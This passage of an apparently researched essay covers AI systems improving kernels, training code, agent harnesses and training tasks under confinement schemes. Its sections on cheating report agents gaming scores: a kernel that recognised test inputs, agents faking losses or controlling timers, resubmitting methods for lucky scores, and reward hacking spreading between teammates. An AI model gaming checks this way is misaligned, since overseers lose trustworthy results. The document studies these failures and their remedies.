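| Algorithm | Equals AB for all matrices | Proof-checked | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
| Kernel | Same product with any tile size | Correct by construction, speed metric-scored | 23% faster |
| Compiled code | Same output as the original code | Test-checked, then reviewed by experts | 32% faster |
| Scheduler | Each job gets a machine that can run it | Correct by construction, ranking metric-scored | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
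| Circuit | Same bits for every input | Verification tools and designers | Unnecessary bits removed |

A scheme that admits only proofs can still include work on making programs faster, even though speed always has to be measured. The AI can hand over the new program with a proof that it gives the same output as the old one, and people can time it themselves.

### Faster kernels in 2026

AI companies now routinely use AI for this work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a one-year update, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, one of which contains a circuit it proposed. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, a job that previously took people months. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the company's production kernels. This and the model's other work on kernels cut the cost of serving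 users by 20%.

The best documented kernel result comes from a public competition. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which keeps training a language model on the one problem it is trying to solve. The system was applied to TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure model AlphaFold that human experts had already competed to speed up. Each candidate kernel received a reward inversely proportional to its running time, or zero if it failed the correctness checks. The system started from an unoptimized kernel and the open model gpt-oss-120b, and went through 50 rounds of 512 candidates for about $500.

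| Chip | Best human kernel (µs) | TTT-Discover (µs) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,531.5 | 2,198.2 | 51% |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,371.1 | 1,161.2 | 15% |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,038.9 | 914.2 | 12% |
| AMD MI300X | 2,515.8 | 1,555.7 | 38% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the gain as more than 15% on every chip, which slightly overstates the B200 result. The loop timed candidates only on the H100, so the gains on the other chips came without optimizing for them. Without the extra training, the same model produced 25,600 kernels, and the best took 5,390 µs on the H100, slower than the fifth-best human entry. The competition's organizers judged that the winning kernel took a similar approach to the best human solutions but executed it better. It combined many small operations to avoid moving data in and out of memory.

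The organizers also pointed out that the kernel stores intermediate values as 16-bit numbers. The competition's tolerances allow this, but it could cause numerical problems in a full model. Passing a test with a tolerance doesn't show that the small difference in output will be acceptable elsewhere.

### From tests to proofs

Tests can miss errors far worse than rounding. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which AI models try to write kernels faster than those in PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write their models. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognized the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed, with an apparent 374-fold speedup. When the tests included negated and rescaled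 inputs and PyTorch used the chip's fast matrix units, the best model's kernels ran at 0.88 times PyTorch's speed on average, down from 1.43 times under the old rules. The models could not test and revise their kernels, so this figure is a poor guide to what a search loop can do. Agents that could revise their kernels also cheated in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gaming the visible score on kernel tasks 55% of the time at first and 32% after the system had improved its own code.

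A proof of equivalence rules out the ReLU trick because it must also cover negative numbers. In the last few months of 2026, such proofs became practical for real kernels. In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026), experts describe a GPU and its operations once in Lean, and a fixed translator turns each new kernel into a Lean object. AI agents then prove, in three stages, that no two threads interfere with each other's memory, that a division of the kernel into manageable segments is faithful to the whole, and that the segments together compute the same thing as the PyTorch version.

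The first stage catches a kind of bug that tests easily miss. In one example, a matrix-multiplication kernel of about 300 lines is missing one line that makes the threads wait for one another. The kernel can still pass every test because the threads may happen to finish in the right order on a given chip, but nothing guarantees that they always will.

Using LARK, the open model GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 single-operation kernels correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five that combine several operations. LARK rejected all 42 kernels into which the team had deliberately put an error. It also proved nine of ten kernels adapted from popular software for running language models, after small rewrites, and found interfering threads in the tenth. That bug was harmless, since the kernel discards the value it reads. The proofs treat numbers as exact, so they establish nothing about rounding, and they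 don't detect writes outside the memory that the kernel should use. (A verified compiler, such as the one Xavier Leroy described in 2009, doesn't solve this problem. Its proof covers the compiler's own translation and leaves open whether the program it translates does what the PyTorch version does.)

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) instead reason about the 32-bit numbers that the chip uses. Claude Opus 5 wrote 30 kernels and proved that each matched its PyTorch version, and 22 of them also passed a separate check of thread and memory safety. GPT-5.6 Terra, the other model they tried, did the same for 18 kernels, 11 of which passed the safety check. The proofs apply to a translation of each kernel that runs one step at a time, and they assume that functions such as the exponential behave identically in the kernel and the PyTorch version.

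The method rejects differences as small as the sign of a zero. Computers store both 0 and −0, and PyTorch's ReLU turns −0 into 0. One of Opus 5's kernels replaced a number with zero only if it was below zero. Because −0 doesn't count as below zero, the kernel returned it unchanged, and the checker rejected the kernel until the model rewrote that comparison.

Operators who insist on identical bits give up some of the speed, because a faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different bits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Such a kernel can be proved correct for exact numbers, but that proof doesn't cover the rounding. A proof about the actual bits would fail for a kernel that rounds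 differently, and for TTT-Discover's 16-bit shortcut.

Proofs also cover part of training. *TorchLean* (2026) is a Lean framework for neural networks with a verified procedure for computing gradients in the kinds of program it supports. Browne and colleagues used it to state what each PyTorch program means.

### Why 23% became 1%

A kernel that is 23% faster takes 81.3% of its former time (1/1.23), a saving of 18.7%. If that saving cut Gemini's training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5.3% of the total (1/18.7). In a 100-day training run, it would have taken 5.3 days before the speedup and 4.3 days after, and even a kernel that took no time would have saved only 5.3 days.

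Small gains at different layers multiply. A 1% shorter run and 0.7% more computing resources allow (1/0.99) × 1.007 ≈ 1.017 times as much training, if training gets its share of the recovered resources. Sixty-nine gains that each cut the remaining time by 1% would halve it, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50, but there are not 69 such kernels to improve. If kernels accounted for the whole run and each became 23% faster, the 100 days would shrink to 81.3. Halving the time would require more than three such speedups to every kernel, because 1.23³ is only 1.86.

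The gains are still worth having. A 1% saving on a $100 million training run would be worth $1 million, and the whole TriMul search cost about $500. OpenAI's 20% saving is much larger than Gemini's 1% partly because it came from work on many kernels rather than one. It applies to running models rather than training them, but each dollar then pays for 25% more use, and a company can move the freed chips to research.

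### Whether the gains run out

The chip's top speed limits how much faster an equivalent program can be. If a kernel already does arithmetic at 60% of that speed, no other program that does the same arithmetic on the same chip can be more than 1.67 (1/0.6) times as fast. Well-tuned kernels leave even less room for improvement. On a second competition task, a kernel for running DeepSeek's language models, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry by a significant margin.

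Later results on TriMul also suggest a limit to further speedups. TTT-Discover reached 1,161 µs on the H100 in January 2026. In February, *Aster* (2026) reported 1,114 µs and *K-Search* (2026) reported 1,030 µs. In October, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reported 1,129 µs for its own kernel and 1,262 µs for TTT-Discover's, both measured in the same software. The later systems have therefore cut the time by roughly another tenth. A newer version of the compiler cut the time of TTT-Discover's unchanged code by almost as much, from 1,262 to 1,164 µs.

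These limits apply to a single operation on a single chip. Meta runs its models on several kinds of chip, and each operation needs a kernel for each kind. When a kernel is missing, part of the model has to run on other machines, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay. *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's system for writing kernels with AI, produced correct ones for all 480 combinations of operation and platform that it tried. Its kernels made production workloads 1.25 to 17 times faster, and writing them took hours instead of weeks. New chips and new kinds of model will keep requiring kernels that nobody has tuned, so a confined AI could continue to find such gains for years, though each would be limited.

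Fast kernels may also affect which research ideas succeed. A new kind of network layer is often compared with an old one whose kernels engineers have tuned for years, and it can look worse only because its own kernel is slow. If an AI can write a good kernel in an afternoon, the comparison is fairer and researchers can pursue ideas they would otherwise have dropped, even though the AI has only written a program that matches its specification.

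The kernel doesn't improve the training method, however. With the same data and number of steps, a faster but equivalent program produces the same model for less money. Larger gains usually come from changing what the program computes. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models while also improving the model's quality. Because the improved model was a different model, the change couldn't have been proved equivalent, and Klarna had to judge it by experiment.

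## Automated experiments scored by a number

A change to what the training code computes, such as a new optimizer or a new kind of layer, can't be checked against the old program's output. Researchers can judge it only by training a model with it and measuring the result. An AI can repeat that test without a person, using the same kind of propose-and-score loop that AlphaEvolve used to search for faster kernels. Here the AI edits the training script, and the score measures the trained model.

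### The loop

```
best = the current training script
best_score = validation loss of a small model trained with best
repeat until the money or the time runs out:
    candidate = the AI's edit of best
    train a small model with candidate for a fixed time
    score = that model's validation loss
    if score < best_score:
        best = candidate
        best_score = score
    otherwise discard candidate
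    log the edit and its score for the AI to read
```

The validation loss is the model's loss on text it did not see in training. The time limit stops the AI from lowering the loss by training for longer. Some versions instead set a target loss and score a script by how much time, or how many training steps, it needs to reach that target.

If operators accept work scored by a metric, the loop fits inside a confinement scheme, since the computer keeps or discards each script without human input. But this is the weakest of the three grades of check, because the loop only compares two noisy measurements. Both measurements come from one small model on one set of text, while the developers want a large model that is good at many things.

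### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, made the loop famous in March 2026 with his autoresearch project. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy gave a coding agent the complete training code for a small language model, 630 lines of Python, and let the agent run for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still small model, its training time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, tried the same method overnight on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

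Some critics replied that AI labs had run loops like this for years as AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings. But AutoML systems mostly try random or evolutionary variations, whereas Karpathy's agent could read papers, write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The agent therefore both chose and ran the experiments, though it could edit only one file and optimized only one score.

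The two days of experiments did not make the agent better at research, because it had tuned a much smaller model that cannot do research and its own weights and code had not changed. Karpathy nevertheless expects every leading lab to work this way, with many agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones, and with human help optional.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The longest public record of such work is the nanoGPT speedrun, a competition started by the researcher Keller Jordan in 2024. Contestants try to train a language model with 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. They may change almost anything in the training script. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

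METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, sorted these records by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Four of them are officially credited to an AI agent together with a human. The table compares these four with three of the deepest human contributions.

| Record | Main contributor | Change | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Human | Muon, a new optimizer | Breakthrough |
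| 58 | Human | Paired Head Attention, a new way to relate tokens to one another | Deep |
| 62 | Human | Bigram Hash Embedding, which feeds information about pairs of tokens into each layer | Deep |
| 32 | Hiverge (AI) | Better use of several GPUs, adjusted connections between layers | Shallow to moderate |
| 60 | Locus (AI) | A combined kernel for computing the loss | Shallow to moderate |
| 69 | Aster (AI) | Better memory access in kernels | Shallow to moderate |
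| 72 | Station (AI) | A higher minimum step size, short texts first | Shallow to moderate |

The optimizer Muon is an example of a deep idea. The weights of a layer form a matrix, and so does their averaged gradient M, which can be written as M = UΣVᵀ. U and V hold directions, and Σ holds the strength of the gradient along each one. Muon steps along UVᵀ, which it approximates with a few matrix multiplications that GPUs do quickly. This drops the strengths, so the weights change about as much along directions where the gradient is weak as along those where it is strong. Developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted Muon. The blogger varunneal quotes Jordan as saying "I only trust speedruns" and that he sees no relationship between how good a paper on an optimizer looks and whether the optimizer works.

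Four records are too few to prove that AI agents have shallower ideas than people. METR found these records similar to other recent entries, and nobody has published how much the human partners steered the agents. Station found that compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the script's settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Most of the 31-fold speedup did not require new ideas. Techniques imported from papers or libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6. A confined AI that knows the literature could do much of the importing and adapting.

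Two teams have since let agents run for much longer. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code spent two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Its run was not necessarily faster, because this version ignores how long each step takes.

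The agents were good at tuning settings and combining published methods. When Prime Intellect allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent improved on the starting point. Both depended on methods that people kept publishing during the contest, and Claude Code found one of the most useful methods only because the team had to restart the agent. The team intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

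In July, METR (2026) compared agents with people by cost. It started six models from record 78 and let each spend up to $10,000 on model usage and GPUs over five days. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% of speedup, so $10,000 of human work would buy about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 found a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no lasting speedup.

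METR expresses this as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would have achieved the same gain. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people need $10,000 for each 1% gain, the horizons become $14,400 and $9,400. METR's setup also wasted money on experiments, which took 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Both models are older than Claude Opus 5.5, and METR did not test people working with agents, which is how most labs would use them.

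The speedrun's model is about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and cannot help set the next record. The training method improves, but the agents stay the same unless a developer uses the method to train a new one, as could happen with Muon.

### Agents that rewrite agents

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary code that controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and which of its attempts are developed further. Since the harness is code, an agent can edit it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents an early example, an agent that could change its entire Python codebase and improved itself without a separate agent.

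Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI tested the idea with a system named AIDE². In its inner loop, a research agent edits programs to raise their scores. In its outer loop, another agent edits the research agent's harness, and the score is how well the edited agent does on a set of AI research tasks. These include training models, solving hard programming contest puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses. Each agent has a fixed budget per task, so it cannot raise its score by using more resources.

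Over eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's own product, which people had spent two years developing. The final agent also matched or beat the product on four benchmarks that were not used in the run, including one on weather forecasting that was unlike any of the training tasks. The original agent always built on its best-scoring attempt and put its entire history into every prompt. The final agent pursued several strategies at once and replaced the full history with a short summary, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter.

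The final agent was therefore better at improving other programs, but the run did not show that it was better at improving itself. Weco's product, which did not change during the run, had proposed every rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues tested self-improvement separately, in what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the product over three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the product. The new agent reached its final level in about 20 steps rather than 40, but the runs varied so much that the team calls the test inconclusive.

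*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a system that improves a coding agent without using task scores. ELITE makes several independent changes to the agent, reads the resulting code and combines the changes that fit together. Automatic checks confirm only that the new agent runs and has the right interfaces. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the agent rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two systems that chose rewrites by task scores, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 86.7% and 88.3% but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. An operator who banned metric-scored work but allowed tests would therefore not prevent this kind of self-improvement. A better programmer may also be better at rewriting itself, but the benchmark tests only how well the agent programs.

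In *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), a leader agent directs a team of researcher agents and, after each project, revises the team's instructions, notes and scripts for later ones. The system's GPU kernels had a mean speedup 32–37% higher than those of a single-agent baseline. That comparison covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the revisions helped.

The language model's weights stayed fixed in AIDE², ELITE and AREAL-RSI. A better harness gets more out of an existing model and could speed up the work of training a new one, but none of the three systems trained its own successor.

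### Alignment failures as a score

The loop can also work on safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions (sycophancy) and compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The agents shared results through a forum and a leaderboard.

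Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues computed the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.4 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

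The methods reduced all ten failures. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw, to nearly all the automated multi-turn audits, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

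The agents were improving other models, not themselves. In one experiment, though, a model helped train a slightly stronger one, which is close to the loop that worries critics of confinement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised that model's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The best method needed only about 2,400 examples. This kind of training changes how a successor behaves without necessarily making it more capable, so banning a confined AI from all AI work would also prevent some safety research.

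### Lucky scores

The loop keeps whichever script has the better score, so it also keeps scripts that scored well by chance. In the optimizer example, the loss varied between runs of the same script with a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose an AI tries 150 changes that do nothing and runs each once. The best of the 150 will probably appear about 2.6 standard deviations, or 0.05, better than the starting script, while the optimizer that was actually better gained only 0.03. Averaging eight runs of each change divides the standard deviation by √8, which reduces this chance gain to about 0.02.

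METR asked its agents to confirm promising scripts with eight runs, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 still logged steady progress that disappeared entirely when METR reran their scripts at least 40 times each. Agents sometimes exploit this kind of luck deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 agent attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The speedrun's optimizer contest guards against lucky results by requiring a result to clear a statistical margin. In AIDE², the effect of luck could compound, because a rewrite that wins by luck becomes the version that every later rewrite starts from.

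The loop can also discard good ideas. Prime Intellect's agents often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate (the size of the training step), and Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down as planned. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that an idea may be valuable even if its first implementation scores poorly.

### From small models to large ones

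A gain on a small model can vanish on a large one, as the invented optimizer's lead seemed to do. METR warns that training a model with 124 million weights is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an online analysis of the speedrun, raises the same concern. A loop that scores only small models could also discard an idea that barely helps at that size but would help more at a larger one. This error may do more harm, because a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, cited by METR, found that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

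The evidence on how often gains carry over to larger models is encouraging but limited to modest increases in size. Karpathy's 20 changes worked on a model with twice as many layers, and the alignment methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Muon worked on models at the scale of Kimi K2, but it was a human idea and the best of 77 records. Testing a method at full scale can cost millions of dollars, so nobody can run hundreds of these tests.

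Karpathy's proposal to promote the best ideas to larger and larger models would keep the cost down. If training a model costs ten times as much at each stage and one idea in ten moves up, the total cost of each stage stays the same. Of 1,000 initial ideas, one would reach the fourth stage, where the model costs 1,000 times as much to train as the first. A confined AI could run the first stages alone, but an idea promoted because of a lucky early score would waste money at every later stage.

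### Cheating the score

Agents sometimes raise their score without doing the job. In early versions of METR's speedrun task, agents tried to cheat by controlling the clock, making up the loss or loading an already trained model. METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files that agents could not edit and had the program check that the model was untrained. Agents still used subtler tricks. One trained until the loss happened to touch the target, and another froze part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. The speedrun's maintainer rejected both as brittle.

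An agent can achieve a real speedup without discovering anything new. When METR started agents from a speedrun record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used ones that people had found after that date, which were evidently in its training data. METR discarded those runs and started again from a record recent enough that the models showed no knowledge of later improvements.

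Srikanth and colleagues tested for another kind of false speedup. They had agents write GPU kernels that ran fast in isolation, then used each kernel in training a real model to see how much of the speedup remained. Weco's product gamed the score 39% of the time in that test. The grade had not rewarded honesty on kernels, so the fall in the rate of gaming from 55% to 32% over AIDE²'s run was a side effect of the other changes. One rewrite repaired a faulty scoring script instead of exploiting it.

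Cheating can also spread when agents see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test input, so an honest agent could not pass. They also told agents to report a task they could not complete.

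Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared log of submissions, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The cheating carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Once a cheat had been accepted, though, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

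A single sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to start the cheating. This bears directly on the loop, which keeps whatever scores best. Among agents who worked alone and read the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 among those who worked in teams with an empty log and did not read it. Models differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. The rates would also probably be lower in ordinary AI research, where an honest agent can usually improve the score.

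### What hidden tests fix

The usual remedy is to hide the deciding test from the agents. AIDE² showed each agent one score but graded it on private data, and its gains carried over to outside benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block access to their held-out benchmark. They also found that agents that worked on only one visible benchmark produced methods that did not generalize, so using several different ones mattered too. Some agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or misled the program that reviewed their plans, but none of these attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard.

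A hidden test stops being independent once someone uses it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues picked the methods for their final checks by their scores on the hidden benchmark, so they relied on separate audits as the real test. A hidden test can also miss the same problems as the visible one. If both use small models, neither will show that a gain disappears at larger scale. AIDE²'s final agent was selected on hidden data throughout, yet it still gamed about a third of the kernel tasks.

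Rejecting a cheat doesn't stop other agents from copying it. Vaid had an AI reviewer judge each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the shared log also cheated. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not test that remedy or whether deleting rejected cheats from the log would help. Cutting agents off from one another's work would stop cheats from spreading this way, but it can also worsen their results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a single trial on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%.

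## Checked tasks as training material for the next model

Developers can use an automatic check to choose between two versions of a program. They can also use its result to adjust a model's weights, so that the model becomes more likely to produce answers that pass. This gives a confined AI a second way to strengthen a successor model: it writes exercises and the programs that mark them, and the successor trains on both.

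### Learning from a pass or a fail

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes afterwards and requires only tasks whose results a program can check, not examples to imitate. Each round has four steps.

1. The training code gives the model a task, such as "How many whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 or 11, but not both?"
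2. The model writes many attempts, say 16. They differ because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed.
3. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, 208, and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0. It ignores the reasoning that led to the answer. For a programming task, it runs the attempt against a set of tests.
4. The training code changes the weights to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable.

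In the fourth step, the code compares each reward r with the rewards of the other attempts at the same task, and then updates the weights:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)
w ← w + η · Σ Aᵢ ∇ln p_w(attempt i)

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets A = +1.73 and each failure gets A = −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that task, so the tasks must be neither trivial nor impossible for the model in training. Practical versions also limit how far one update can move the probabilities.

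OpenAI's o1 model showed in 2024 that this kind of training works, but the first openly documented case came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained only to predict text and gave it no worked solutions. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, for a total of about 5.3 million marked attempts over 10,400 steps. The share of problems it solved on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches without being taught to.

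This first model, R1-Zero, was much weaker at conversation than the finished DeepSeek-R1, scoring 24.7% against 87.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers. To improve on R1-Zero, DeepSeek added ordinary examples and a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Guo and colleagues did not use the reward model for mathematics and code because a model in training learns to fool a neural network more easily than a fixed rule.

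Since then, the tasks have changed a great deal and the algorithm very little. In its report on a newer model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek describes a standard training procedure and attributes "essentially all" of the gains to better synthetic tasks and environments. An environment is a small software workspace, such as a container holding a code project and its tools, where the model takes many steps before a checker inspects the result. DeepSeek now runs millions of these environments at once.

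### Who writes the tasks and the checkers

Toner and colleagues report that at CSET's workshop in July 2025, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models. That was far more than the employee could have made alone. By January 2026, developers were doing this on a much larger scale. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists 320,000 tasks for training agents. Automated pipelines wrote the instructions for 230,000 of them (72%) and also built the environments for 50,000 of those.

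DeepSeek goes a step further and trains the model to make tasks, rewarding it when a task is difficult and free of serious flaws. For coding tasks, several agents divide the work:

- One picks a starting point in a real project and designs a change, along with checks that the finished code must pass.
- Another sets up the container and removes anything that would give away the solution.
- Several more attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts to look for mistakes in the task itself.
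- A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes through inspection again.

*ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what AI-written checkers contribute. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topic keywords and had it write small Python programs, each with a puzzle generator and an answer checker. In one program, the generator fills a grid with random numbers, and the puzzle is to find the path from one corner to the other with the smallest sum. The checker computes that sum with a standard algorithm. The researchers filtered out flawed programs and those whose difficulty setting made no difference, which left 418. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 16,000 puzzles from these programs.

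| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (logic and common sense) | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| BBEH (a harder version of BBH) | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.8 | 14.0 |

The mathematics scores rose even though He and colleagues supplied no mathematics problems from real sources. The relative gain on BBH was 14% when they trained with checkers written in code, but 4% when they trained on answers that an AI had worked out itself. A program can mark answers to puzzles that its author could not reliably solve by reasoning in words, because checking is often easier than solving and because a computer can run the algorithm. So the AI that writes the exercises does not have to be better at them than the model that trains on them, and a confined AI could help train a successor that reasons better than it does.

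Many AI-written environments are broken, however. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), an AI generated websites for agents to practise on, but only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Agents learn nothing useful from failing impossible tasks, and training on verified websites produced better agents. As a safeguard, the AI in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) writes the instructions, tests, container and reference solution together, and the environment enters the training set only if the solution passes the tests. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that checkers made only of code sometimes reject correct work when the environment has small faults. The best results came from having a language model judge the work using the recorded changes in the environment, which strict confinement would not allow. DeepSeek's agents also often tried to game their checkers, as the agents in propose-and-score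 loops did.

A confinement scheme that accepts test-checked work would allow most of this, since an environment is a program and a reference solution shows that it runs. Even a scheme that accepts only proofs yields training material. Anyone can hide the proof of a theorem, ask a new model to find one, and use the proof checker to mark the attempts. Dalrymple and colleagues' library of formal facts would also serve as a set of exercises. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), an MIT thesis, tried something similar, with rewards based on Dafny's verifier. The model's reward rose quickly, but programs that merely compiled earned partial credit, so the rise alone did not show that the model had become better at writing verified code.

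### Whether the gains spread beyond checkable work

Mathematics and code have checkers, while legal advice, medical judgement and conversation mostly do not. How much a successor improves at those depends on how well its training transfers to kinds of task it did not include.

In the most favourable experiment, from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement from a checker, and the other learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

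| Test | Before (%) | With a checker (%) | By imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Training with a checker improved every score, though the gains in medicine and instruction-following were small. Imitation did about as well on mathematics but damaged other abilities.

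Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 tests. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 in the others. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on tests of law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. Hu and colleagues then trained a small model on only mathematics, using 40,000 problems. It gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, and the gap widened for a while during training.

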